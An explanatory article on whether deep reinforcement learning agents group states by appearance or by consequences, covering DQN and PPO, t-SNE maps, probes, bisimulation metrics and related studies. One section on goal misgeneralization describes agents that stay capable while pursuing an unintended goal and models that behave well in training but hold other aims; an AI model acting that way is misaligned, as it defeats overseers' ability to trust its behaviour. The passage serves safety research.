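# Do deep reinforcement learning agents represent states by future consequences or by surface appearance?

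## What is the difference between representing a state by its consequences and by its appearance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. It receives an observation, such as the pixels of a video game screen, and passes it through successive layers of simple units, each of which computes a number called its activation. The final layer gives the action or a score for each possible action, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. The part of the network that processes the observation is the encoder, and the list of activations it produces is the agent's representation.

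The network represents each situation as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so any two situations are some distance apart. They may be close together because they look alike, or because they lead to the same rewards and later situations, even if they look different. Which of these holds, for which agents and to what extent, is an empirical question that is harder to test than it first seems.

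### A corridor with coloured walls

For example, an agent might start up to ten steps from an exit at one end of a corridor. It can step forward or back, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. The walls are red in some episodes and blue in others, which changes only how the corridor looks. The agent sees a picture that is mostly wall, with the exit door as a rectangle that grows as the agent gets closer.

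The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, the reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The state is the underlying situation, here the colour and the distance to the exit. The observation is what the agent receives, and a single observation may not reveal the whole state.

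A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards,

G = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

so a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always walks forward has a value of 1 when it stands one step from the exit, 0.9 at two steps and about 0.43 at nine. In general V = 0.9^(d−1) at distance d, and the wall colour appears nowhere in the formula.

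Two states that are both two steps from the exit, one with red walls and one with blue, differ in most of their pixels but have the same consequences. Two states with red walls, one two steps from the exit and the other nine, look much alike, but one has twice the value of the other. A representation based on appearance groups the two red-walled states together, while one based on value groups the two states that are two steps from the exit.

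"Consequences" can refer to rewards, values, actions or transitions, which can each define a different notion of sameness between states. The best action in this corridor is always to step forward, so a representation that reflected only the chosen action could put all twenty states at a single point. If the exit were in the middle instead, a state three steps to its left and one three steps to its right would have equal values but opposite best actions. Bisimulation, a strict notion of sameness, requires two states to have matching rewards and matching futures under every action.

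A network can also represent states partly by appearance and partly by value. For example, it might place the red and blue two-step states a tenth as far apart as the two red ones. The mix may also differ between layers, because the first layer responds to small patches of pixels, while the last hidden layer feeds directly into the agent's decision. Researchers should therefore say which layer they mean by "the representation".

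### DQN and PPO

Most of the evidence concerns two training methods. The deep Q-network, or DQN, comes from Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, who trained one network design separately on 49 Atari games, using only the pixels, the score and a count of lives. The network takes in four recent frames and puts out an estimate of Q for every action. Training draws stored moments of past play (state, action, reward, next state) and shrinks the squared error

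( r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ) )²

where θ stands for the network's weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The trained agent then nearly always takes the action with the highest Q. Methods that learn values and act on them in this way are value-based.

DQN's last hidden layer has 512 units, and its output layer is linear: Q(s,a) = w_a·φ(s) + b_a, where φ(s) is the vector of 512 activations. It follows that

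|Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

so two states with very different Q-values cannot sit almost on top of each other unless the weights are large. No such bound runs the other way. The games have at most 18 actions, which leaves at least 494 independent directions in which the activations can change without changing any Q-value. Wall colour could live in those directions at no cost to the score. The loss forces the last layer to separate states that differ in value, and it does not force the layer to merge states that agree. If merging happens, some other feature of training brings it about.

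Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a learned value function predicted and lowers the probability of the others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains that large updates tend to wreck the policy, so PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. The policy and the value function may share an encoder or have separate ones. If they are separate, the policy's encoder does not need to distinguish states that call for the same action, even where their values differ.

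### The Space Invaders map

The question goes back to a figure in the DQN paper. Mnih and colleagues let their agent play Space Invaders, a game about shooting descending aliens, for two hours of game time. They recorded the agent's last hidden layer at each moment and plotted the results in two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard visualization technique. As they expected, states that looked alike tended to land near each other. But so did some states that looked different and had similar expected reward. Some of these screens differed in the orange bunkers that shelter the player. Their explanation was that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level.

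The picture fits the idea that reward training teaches a network to ignore what does not matter, but it is weak evidence. The paper gives examples without counting how many visually different pairs of equal value ended up close together, or how many did not. According to the figure's caption, full screens and nearly cleared screens occupied opposite corners of the map, which complicates the idea because both had high predicted values (clearing a screen brings a fresh one full of targets). Colouring the points by predicted value adds less evidence than it appears to, because the network computes those predictions from the same activations through a linear layer, so nearby activations get similar colours almost automatically.

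t-SNE first converts distances in the original space into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, using a scale that adapts to how crowded each region is. It then moves points around a plane until their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Because the scale adapts, the map loses much of the information about actual distances. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed that the sizes of clusters on such a map mean nothing, that the gaps between them may mean nothing, and that random noise can produce dramatic clumps at some settings.

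*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves part of this. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points does not change the possible maps, so well-separated clusters and nearly equidistant points can produce the same picture. The order of each point's neighbours also stays the same, so a map might still show correctly which state is nearest to which, but not how much nearer. Even that is not guaranteed, because Bergam and colleagues also constructed pairs of almost identical datasets with entirely different maps. A better algorithm for drawing two-dimensional maps would not remove the difficulty, because according to *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025), the number of dimensions needed to preserve the neighbourhoods of a typical dataset grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

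*Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) suggests the opposite for a DQN playing Demon Attack, another Atari shooting game. It shows pairs of states that looked different but had similar predicted values, and these pairs lay far apart in the DQN's 512 raw activations. They came together only after a further algorithm, trained on how states follow one another in time, re-embedded them. These too are a few selected pairs, so the two studies show that both patterns occur but give little evidence about which is typical.

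### Three kinds of test

Similarity analysis compares activations directly. Researchers measure the distance between the activations for many pairs of states, in the full space and without first applying a map, and test whether it is predicted by differences in pixels, value, action, or what happens next. How informative the result is depends on the choice of pairs. Successive frames of a game look alike and also have similar values, so a sample of ordinary play will support either interpretation. The informative pairs look alike but have different consequences, or look different but have similar consequences, like the red and blue states at equal distance from the exit. An untrained network is a useful baseline, because similar images give similar activations even with random weights.

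A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. If a linear probe trained on the corridor agent's hidden layer can recover the distance to the exit, the layer encodes that distance in an easily readable form.

A linear probe trained on the raw image, rather than on the agent's activations, could estimate the distance to a door by adding up door-coloured pixels, because the door covers more pixels when it is near. If an agent has no memory, its activations are a function of the current observation and contain no information that the observation lacks. The encoder can only make that information easier to read or discard it. A probe's score on the activations is therefore informative only when compared with the score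 of a second probe trained on the raw observation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline to test whether an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban represented its future moves or whether the probes were computing them.

Probes and similarity analysis can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose the corridor agent represents each state with two numbers. The first is 0 if the walls are red and 10 if they are blue, and the second is one tenth of the distance to the exit. A linear probe can recover the distance perfectly. But the red states at two and nine steps from the exit are only 0.7 apart, while the red and blue states at two steps are 10 apart, so similarity analysis would show that the representation groups states by appearance. A good probe score therefore shows that a representation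 contains a quantity, but not that the quantity determines which states are close together.

Probing also does not show that the agent uses the quantity. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review of the method, notes that probes are mainly useful to someone who already has an idea of which properties matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing should serve only to generate hypotheses, because a network's activations may encode a concept that the network never uses.

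Checking whether an agent uses the information it stores takes a causal intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the two-number corridor agent, a researcher would overwrite the first number and then the second. If the estimated value changes only when the second is overwritten, the agent ignores colour despite storing it prominently. Bush and colleagues intervened by adding a probe's own weight vector to the activations at chosen squares of the puzzle, to push the agent onto a longer route than it would normally take. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size, since a large enough disturbance changes behaviour whatever it encodes. In one set of levels, the random vectors produced the intended detour about 30 percent of the time.

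### Goals that differ from the intended one

What an agent represents is relevant to a problem in AI safety called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) uses the term for an agent that remains capable outside its training conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. For instance, in the platform game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end generally ran past it to the end of the level once it was moved. An agent that loses its competence in new surroundings can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that one that stays competent and has the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

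If the intended goal and the learned one call for the same actions during training, behaviour there cannot show which one the agent has, which is one reason to examine the agent's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a gap between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to the more sophisticated failures, such as a model that behaves well in training but has other aims.

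Internal evidence from the training observations alone does not solve this problem, however. Suppose a lamp hangs over the exit of the corridor in every training episode. A representation ordered by distance to the lamp and one ordered by distance to the exit are then identical on every observation the agent has received, and both predict reward perfectly. To tell them apart, a researcher still has to produce an image with the lamp and the exit in different places. But the agent need not act on that image, because the researcher can feed it to the network and check whether the activations track the lamp or the exit.

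## When do two states have the same consequences?

Most exact definitions of "same consequences" treat a red state and a blue state in the corridor as equivalent when they are equally far from the exit, but the definitions differ on many other pairs of states. An encoder can fit one definition closely and another hardly at all, so the claim that an agent represents states by their consequences is vague without a definition of "same consequences".

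*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the main candidate rules for grouping states in a hierarchy, where finer rules keep more distinctions between states. In lecture slides, Josiah Hanna treats the first few layers of a neural network as such a rule. This is only loosely accurate, because these layers, called an encoder, map each state to a point in space rather than assign it to a group. Comparing an encoder with these rules therefore also requires a measure of how different two states are.

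### Bisimulation and coarser groupings

Bisimulation is the finest rule in the hierarchy. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003 from the theory of concurrent processes, and Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate their definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy, for every action a,

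r(s,a) = r(t,a), and P(C|s,a) = P(C|t,a) for every group C

where P(C|s,a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in C. Two states are bisimilar if some such grouping puts them together. Because the condition on transitions compares groups, a red state may lead to a red state and a blue state to a blue one, provided that those two also belong together.

The grouping is simple to compute, even though its definition looks circular. The procedure starts with all states in one group, splits any group whose members violate a condition, and repeats the splitting until nothing changes. In the corridor, the first round separates the two states one step from the exit, where a forward step gives a reward of 1. The second round separates the two states that are two steps away, because a forward step from them leads into the group just formed. After nine rounds there are ten groups, each with one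 red and one blue state, because colour never causes a split.

The next rule in the hierarchy groups states whose Q-values match for every action under every policy (strictly, every policy that treats the grouped states alike). A coarser rule requires a match only in Q*, the Q-values of an optimal policy. A still coarser rule groups states that have the same best action, with the same value for that action. The coarsest rule, action equivalence under an optimal policy, requires only the same best action.

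Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give an example in which each step down this list removes a variable. An agent crosses a grid, and the state consists of its column, its row, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter with a fixed penalty. Neither helps the agent reach its destination. A grouping that preserves Q* has to keep the colour, the row and the column, because the colour affects the Q-value of an action that the agent should never take. Row and column are enough to preserve the best action and its value, and column is enough to preserve the best action alone. Whether colour is relevant in this task therefore depends on which definition is used, as does whether it counts as a distractor.

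A grouping of states may preserve everything a finished policy uses and still be inadequate for learning that policy. Walsh and colleagues summarize results on Q-learning, the method underlying DQN, when it treats each group as a single state. It converges to an optimal policy if the grouping preserves the one-step model, the Q-values of all policies or Q*, but can converge to a worse policy if the grouping is based on action equivalence. Merged states share one value estimate even if their true values differ, and the resulting error spreads to the states that lead to them, where it can make the wrong action look best.

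This is a reason to expect value-trained networks to keep more distinctions than their behaviour requires. It is not a strong reason, because the results concern fixed groups of states, each with its own table entry, while a deep network changes its representation as it learns.

### A distance instead of a verdict

Bisimulation gives only a yes or a no, and tiny differences can change the answer. Ferns and colleagues describe two states that lead to a rewarding state with probabilities p and q and otherwise have the same prospects. If p and q differ by a thousandth, the states are not bisimilar, although for any practical purpose they are the same. Estimates from data almost never match exactly, so Ferns and colleagues replaced the verdict with a distance:

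d(s,t) = max over a of [ c_R |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + c_T W1(d)(P(s,a), P(t,a)) ]

c_R weights the difference in immediate reward, and c_T weights the difference in what follows. W1 is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. Ferns and colleagues call it the Kantorovich metric and explain it as a transport problem. Each possible next state of s holds a supply equal to its probability, and each possible next state of t has a demand equal to its probability. Shipping one unit from u to v costs d(u,v). W1 is the lowest total cost of meeting all the demands.

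Suppose an action in one state leads to the red or the blue one-step state with equal probability, and in another state always leads to the red one. W1 between these two distributions is zero, because matching them only requires moving half the probability from blue to red, and those two states are at distance zero. If every action has a single certain outcome, all the probability moves from one next state to the other, so W1 is the distance between them.

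Since d appears on both sides of the equation, the metric is a fixed point, a distance function that the right-hand side maps to itself. One can compute it by starting with a distance of zero between all states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more step of the future. Ferns and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1 and require c_R + c_T ≤ 1, so no distance exceeds 1. Under those conditions, the error after n rounds is at most c_T^n, so with c_T = 0.9 it falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds.

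*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) uses c_R = 1 and c_T = γ instead. Changing c_R only multiplies every distance by the same factor, and these weights make distances easy to compare with values.

For a worked example with these weights, let γ = 0.9 and let there be only one action.

- State s1 pays 0 and leads to s2, which pays 1 and ends the episode.
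- State t pays 0.9 and ends the episode.
- State s1′ is s1 with another wall colour, and leads to a similarly recoloured copy of s2.

The value of s1 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of t is also 0.9. Treat the end of the episode as a state that pays nothing forever. The distance between s2 and the end is then 1, so

d(s1,t) = |0 − 0.9| + 0.9 × d(s2, end) = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8

whereas d(s1,s1′) = 0, because the rewards match at every step. The state nearest to t, apart from t itself, is s2, at a distance of only 0.1, since both pay out at once and end. The metric thus groups states by when rewards arrive as well as by how much they add up to. An encoder organized by value alone would put s1 and t at the same point.

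### The bound on values

States that are close in the bisimulation metric must have similar values. Ferns and colleagues proved that if c_T ≥ γ, then

c_R |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t)

where V* is the value under an optimal policy. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, state a stronger version for the weights 1 and γ, in which the distance also bounds the difference in Q* for every action.

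The proof of the basic bound builds up values and distances in parallel. Set V_0 and d_0 to zero everywhere. Then let V_{n+1}(s) be the largest value, over actions, of r(s,a) + γ E[V_n(s′)], where s′ is the next state. This procedure, called value iteration, converges to V*. Suppose that after n rounds c_R |V_n(u) − V_n(v)| ≤ d_n(u,v) for all pairs of states, which is certainly true at n = 0. The gap between two maxima is never more than the largest gap between matching terms, so

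|V_{n+1}(s) − V_{n+1}(t)| ≤ max over a of [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ |E V_n(s′) − E V_n(t′)| ]

The optimal transport plan pairs portions of probability at the next states u of s with equal portions at the next states v of t. The gap in expected next value is the average of V_n(u) − V_n(v) over those pairs. This gap times c_R is at most the average of d_n(u,v), which is W1(d_n). Because γ ≤ c_T, the right-hand side times c_R is at most d_{n+1}(s,t). The inequality therefore holds after every round and in the limit.

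The condition on c_T is necessary because with c_T = 0, the metric compares only immediate rewards. The corridor states two and nine steps from the exit both give zero reward under either action, so the distance between them would be zero even though their values are 0.9 and 0.43. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) calls a metric with c_T < γ "myopic" and derives a bound for approximate values that includes an extra penalty term for such metrics.

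The scale of the metric also affects how tightly a short distance between two states limits their difference in value. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use weights 1 − c and c. They show that if c ≥ γ, two states within ε of the same reference state differ in value by less than 2ε/(1 − c), which is 200ε when c = 0.99.

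The difference in value between two states does not limit the distance between them. The states s1 and t have equal values but are 1.8 apart, and Castro gives an example with two actions in which the distance between two states of equal value can be arbitrarily large. The best action is a in one state and b in the other. Both states have an optimal value of 10K, where K is the size of the reward, and the distance between them is also 10K.

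The difference between equal value and bisimulation affects what similarity analysis can show. If states with equal values lie close together in an agent's activations, the representation may reflect value without reflecting bisimulation. If they lie far apart, the representation may still reflect consequences, because states with equal values can lead to rewards at different times or after different actions.

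Exact bisimulation distances also take a lot of computation. In the analysis by Ferns and colleagues, computation time grows with the number of actions and slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, which is manageable for a small grid but infeasible for Atari screens. Researchers who work with images must either approximate the metric, often by training an encoder to reproduce it, or test particular pairs of states whose relation they already know.

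### Mirror images

Bisimulation compares what the same action does in two states, so it can separate states that differ only by a reflection. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, illustrate this with a grid of four cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the goal is the top-right cell. Suppose that entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, that moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, and that γ = 0.9.

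The agent should go up from the bottom-right cell and right from the top-left cell. Both cells have a value of 1, and reflecting the grid across its diagonal swaps them. But they are not bisimilar, because going up gives a reward of 1 from the bottom-right cell and 0 from the top-left one. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, their bisimulation distance is 1.9, the same as the distance from either of them to the bottom-left cell, which is a step further from the goal.

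An MDP homomorphism removes the difference by relabelling actions. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) uses this idea to build a general framework for simplifying MDPs. A homomorphism maps each state to a state in a smaller MDP, and maps actions to that MDP's actions separately for each original state. The mapping must preserve rewards and the probabilities of reaching each group of merged states. In the grid, the relabelling swaps up with right and down with left, so the two mirror-image cells become one state whose best action is "move to the goal".

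Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, showed that matching states by an MDP homomorphism is equivalent to a looser kind of bisimulation. Two states match if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and the same probabilities of reaching each group of matching states, and vice versa. The corresponding metric also bounds differences in V* and is never larger than the bisimulation metric, so its bound is at least as tight.

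Taylor and colleagues use the example of a cross-shaped world with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. No two of its 25 cells are bisimilar. After relabelling, the four cells at each distance from the centre match, which leaves seven groups. When the researchers grouped cells by the looser metric and allowed increasingly large errors, the number of groups fell quickly and levelled off at six or seven.

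Homomorphisms do not fit into the hierarchy of Li and colleagues below bisimulation. They merge the two mirror-image cells, which even action equivalence keeps apart because the best actions have different labels. But they separate s1 from t, which a grouping by Q* merges. In the grid, action equivalence can also merge cells with different values. Up and right are equally good from the bottom-left cell, so an optimal policy can go up from both the bottom-left and bottom-right cells. Action equivalence then groups them, although their values are 0.9 and 1.

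A network cannot merge mirror-image states completely, at least not in the layer that feeds its output. If the activations there were identical for the bottom-right and top-left cells, the agent would have the same action probabilities in both, so it could not act optimally in both. An encoder can at most place such states close together and keep a difference that indicates the direction. In a DQN this difference can be small, because the Q* values of the two cells differ by at most 0.1 for any action.

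### Only the actions the agent takes

The maximum over actions in the bisimulation metric includes actions that no sensible agent would choose. Castro calls this pessimism, since two states can end up far apart because of a terrible action that the policy always avoids. He defines an on-policy version, which averages over the policy's own choices:

d^π(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ W1(d^π)(P^π(s), P^π(t))

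where r^π(s) is the expected immediate reward in s under π, and P^π(s) is the distribution over next states. This distance bounds the difference in V^π, the value under that policy. It also dispenses with action labels. In the four-cell grid, an optimal policy earns 1 and finishes from both mirror-image cells, so their on-policy distance is zero.

Suppose, however, that a step backward gives a reward of −1 in red corridors and 0 in blue ones. An agent that always walks forward never receives this penalty, so the on-policy distance between red and blue states equally far from the exit is zero. The metric over all actions puts them at least 1 apart. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, want a representation to keep this kind of information. They argue that an on-policy representation may lack distinctions needed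 to predict the results of other actions, so it will support fewer changes to the environment's dynamics. If an obstacle later forced the corridor agent to step back, the agent would need to know which corridors have the penalty.

Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. The on-policy metric describes what matters for the agent's present behaviour, while the metric over all actions describes what could matter if that behaviour changed. The on-policy metric also changes whenever the policy does, so the target for an encoder that follows it changes during training.

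Averaging also hides differences in how rewards vary. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) construct two states with different pairs of actions. In each state, the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The average reward is one half in both states, and the on-policy distance is zero. They propose instead to draw one action independently from each state and average the absolute difference in reward, which gives a positive distance. But the rewards of two independent draws from the same state also differ half the time, so under this definition a state can be at a positive distance from itself.

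Le Lan and colleagues tested several of these distances on 100 randomly generated MDPs, each with 200 states and five actions. They hid the optimal values of some states and estimated each one from the state's nearest neighbour. The homomorphism metric predicted V* better than the bisimulation metric but, as expected, failed to predict Q*, because matching states may require different actions. A distance defined by differences in Q* predicted Q* particularly well, as its definition almost guarantees. The bisimulation metric performed poorly overall because it distinguishes so many states.

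Random MDPs, however, have no irrelevant surface details such as wall colour, so they leave out the case in which bisimulation should help most. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of distance depends on what one wants to predict than evidence that bisimulation is a bad standard for agents that learn from pixels.

### Where the agent goes, whatever it earns

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, describes a state by the states that will follow it. For a policy π,

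M(s,u) = E[ Σ_t γ^t 1(s_t = u) | s_0 = s ]

is the expected discounted number of visits to u after starting in s, counting the start itself. The row of numbers M(s,·) represents s. The value of s is then the sum over u of M(s,u) r^π(u), so if only the rewards change, the same rows can be reused to find the new values of the same policy.

When the successor representation is applied to individual states, it depends on wall colour. The row for s1 has a 1 at s1 and 0.9 at s2. The row for s1′ has the same numbers, but at the recoloured states. If we leave out the end state, the straight-line distance between the rows for s1 and s1′ is 1.9, while the distance between those for s1 and s2 is only about 1.0. The bisimulation metric gives 0 for s1 and s1′ and 1.9 for s1 and s2. The successor representation places states close together if the agent soon passes from one to the other or goes on to the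 same places, and an agent in a red corridor never reaches a blue one. Versions that add up chosen features instead of visits can leave out colour, but only if the chosen features don't include it.

The table applies the definitions to four pairs of states from the examples. For definitions that require a policy, the table uses the optimal policy that goes up from the bottom-left cell.

| Definition | Merges s1 and s1′ (other colour)? | Merges s1 and t (equal value)? | Merges mirror-image cells? | Merges bottom-left and bottom-right cells? | Relative to |
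|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | yes | no | no | no | reward |
| Equal Q* | yes | yes | no | no | reward |
| Same best action and value | yes | yes | no | no | reward |
| Action equivalence | yes | yes | no | yes | reward, through the optimal policy |
| MDP homomorphism | yes | no | yes | no | reward |
| On-policy bisimulation | yes | no | yes | no | reward and policy |
| Successor representation | no | no | no | no | policy |

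Every definition except the successor representation depends on a reward function. If the exit stopped giving a reward in blue corridors, red and blue states would no longer be bisimilar, even though the pictures and transitions had not changed. If no state gave any reward, all states would be bisimilar, and the ideal representation under bisimulation would map them all to a single point. Value equivalence, a criterion for learned world models that requires only correct values, also depends on the reward function.

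Bisimulation depends on the reward, so an encoder that followed it perfectly under the training reward could discard information that a different reward would make important. The successor representation depends on the policy instead. If it was computed for an agent that always walks forward, it can easily be used to calculate values under new rewards, but it contains no information about what happens to an agent that turns back.

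## What do agents trained only on reward learn?

The loss for a DQN involves only Q-values, and the loss for a PPO policy involves action probabilities. Neither includes a bisimulation metric or a homomorphism, so if an agent's activations follow one of these groupings, it is a by-product of learning to collect reward. The most direct evidence comes from a study of small DQNs by Albers and colleagues and a comparison of DQN with PPO by Halvagal and colleagues. Both found activations organized by consequences, but mainly by value or action, which are narrower notions than bisimulation.

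### Early maps of Atari agents

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) published the first detailed follow-up to the Space Invaders map in *Graying the black box*. They recorded a DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, plotted the activations with t-SNE, and coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, an emulator bug sometimes lets the ball slip through a tunnel in the bricks that the player has not finished digging. These states formed their own cluster, with value estimates as high as those of states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels.

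The high values support that reading, but the separate cluster does not, because an unfinished tunnel also looks different from a finished one. Other observations in the same study suggest that the agent represents states by appearance. At the start of a game, blank frames fill in for the missing history, and these states formed separate zones with wrong value predictions. The value estimates also responded to the pixels that display the score. A t-SNE map cannot show whether consequences or appearance have the stronger influence, so later researchers measured distances between the activations themselves.

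### Small DQNs and exact bisimulation distances

Albers and colleagues chose a task small enough for them to compute every bisimulation distance exactly. The agent stands in one cell of a 3×3 grid, facing some direction, and can step forward or rotate. Reaching the centre gives a reward of 1. Each observation also contains a number, drawn at random from five possible values, that affects nothing. Every situation therefore comes in five versions that look different but have identical consequences. The network has one hidden layer, which feeds directly into the Q-values.

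The researchers measured the straight-line distance between hidden activations for every pair of states. They correlated these distances with the bisimulation distance, with the largest difference in immediate reward for any action, and with the largest difference in Q* for any action. They call a representation ideal if its correlation with the bisimulation distance is 1.

They describe how a network with 50 hidden units changed during training. Before training, a t-SNE map showed one cluster for each value of the superfluous number, so the activations grouped states by appearance. Training then went through three overlapping phases. In the first, the network separated states by rewards a few steps away. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, and until that copy is first updated, only immediate rewards carry any information. States with an immediate reward of 1 therefore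 split off first. After the copy's first update, the states one step further away formed another cluster, followed by states progressively further away.

This sequence resembles the splitting procedure for computing bisimulation, which also works outwards from the reward one step per round. In the second phase, the correlation with the bisimulation metric rose as expected but never reached 1. In the third phase, from around episode 200, it fell, while the correlation with differences in Q* rose to nearly 1 as the agent settled on an optimal policy. The agent had come to represent states with equal Q-values similarly, even where bisimulation distinguishes them.

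Because the five versions of each situation have identical Q-values, a correlation of nearly 1 with Q* also means that their activations ended up close together. Training on reward alone removed most of the effect of appearance, which had dominated this network's activations at the start.

Not every network learned to ignore the superfluous number. The researchers wrote the true situation as a list of zeros with a single 1, so two different situations are about 1.4 apart in the input. They wrote the superfluous number as a fraction between 0 and 1, as another such list, or as a whole number from 0 to 4. With whole numbers, two observations of the same situation can be 4 apart, almost three times the distance between two different situations. Wide networks came closest to bisimulation with the fractions and stayed furthest from it with the whole numbers, so an irrelevant feature is harder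 to remove when it is large in the input.

The number of hidden units also mattered, though the trends were weak. During training, the activations came closest to bisimulation in networks just large enough to converge on an optimal policy, because wider networks could fit the Q-values without first merging equivalent observations. By the end of training, wider networks were closer to bisimulation, because small networks had to arrange their hidden layer by Q-value to produce the right output. The correlations between width and the measures were about −0.12 for the peak and 0.27 for the final value. Albers (2020), in *Learning What to Attend to*, the master's thesis behind the paper, repeated the analysis on other small tasks, including one where the agent cannot observe the whole state, and never obtained the exact ideal representation.

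### Training the ideal representation directly

A network might fail to match the bisimulation metric because it is too small, or because its loss does not ask for a match. Albers and colleagues tested this by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra term that the network minimizes alongside its main loss. For each state i with activations z_i, they computed a target

z_i* = z_i + ½ Σ_{j≠i} ( D·d(i,j) − ‖z_i − z_j‖ ) (z_i − z_j) / ‖z_i − z_j‖

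where d is the bisimulation metric and D sets the overall scale. If two states are too close together, the formula moves each of them half the missing distance away from the other, and if they are too far apart, it moves them closer. The auxiliary loss is the squared distance between the activations and their targets.

In a network with ten hidden units and whole-number inputs, the correlation with the bisimulation metric at the end of training was 0.11 without the auxiliary loss and 0.98 with it. Even a very small network can therefore hold an almost ideal representation, but training on reward alone did not produce one. When the researchers reduced the weight of the auxiliary loss to zero partway through training and continued on reward alone, networks with many hidden units began to distinguish the superfluous number again, so reward training can also undo merging that the auxiliary loss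 produced.

Networks trained with the auxiliary loss, which had the almost ideal representation, usually generalized better. When the researchers drew new values of the superfluous number from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training, these networks chose optimal actions more often for small and moderate ranges but less often for extremely wide ones. A representation organized by Q* puts states with different best actions about twice as far apart, on average, as states with the same best action (0.333 against 0.175). In the ideal representation, the two averages are almost equal (0.144 and 0.141), so a large disturbance more easily pushes a state into a region where the network picks the wrong action.

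In another test, the researchers changed how actions move the agent, froze the hidden layer, and trained a new output layer. Errors in the new Q-values were generally smaller when the representation was closer to bisimulation and larger when it was closer to Q*. This fits the definitions, because grouping states by Q* can discard information about transitions needed for a new task. However, the auxiliary loss requires the exact metric for every pair of states, so it does not extend to tasks with images.

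### DQN and PPO in the same maze

Halvagal and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the learning method. They compared DQN and PPO agents in a maze modeled on one from a study of mouse navigation, where reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. The networks received an image of the maze from above. Both agents had identical encoders, with two layers that process image patches followed by two layers of 128 units. In PPO, the policy and the value function shared the encoder.

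After training, the researchers recorded the activations for every state, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They then compared the average similarity of all pairs with that of homomorphic pairs and that of pairs with the same optimal action. In the DQN, homomorphic pairs were much more similar than average and same-action pairs were not. In PPO, the pattern was reversed. Both agents solved the maze, so the difference was hard to detect from their behaviour. Both patterns appeared before performance peaked.

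Some homomorphic pairs also share an optimal action, which could blur this comparison. Only 2.4 percent of all pairs are homomorphic, while 30 percent share an optimal action. Of the homomorphic pairs, 62 percent also share an action, but only 5 percent of the same-action pairs are homomorphic, which is too few to explain why PPO represents same-action states similarly.

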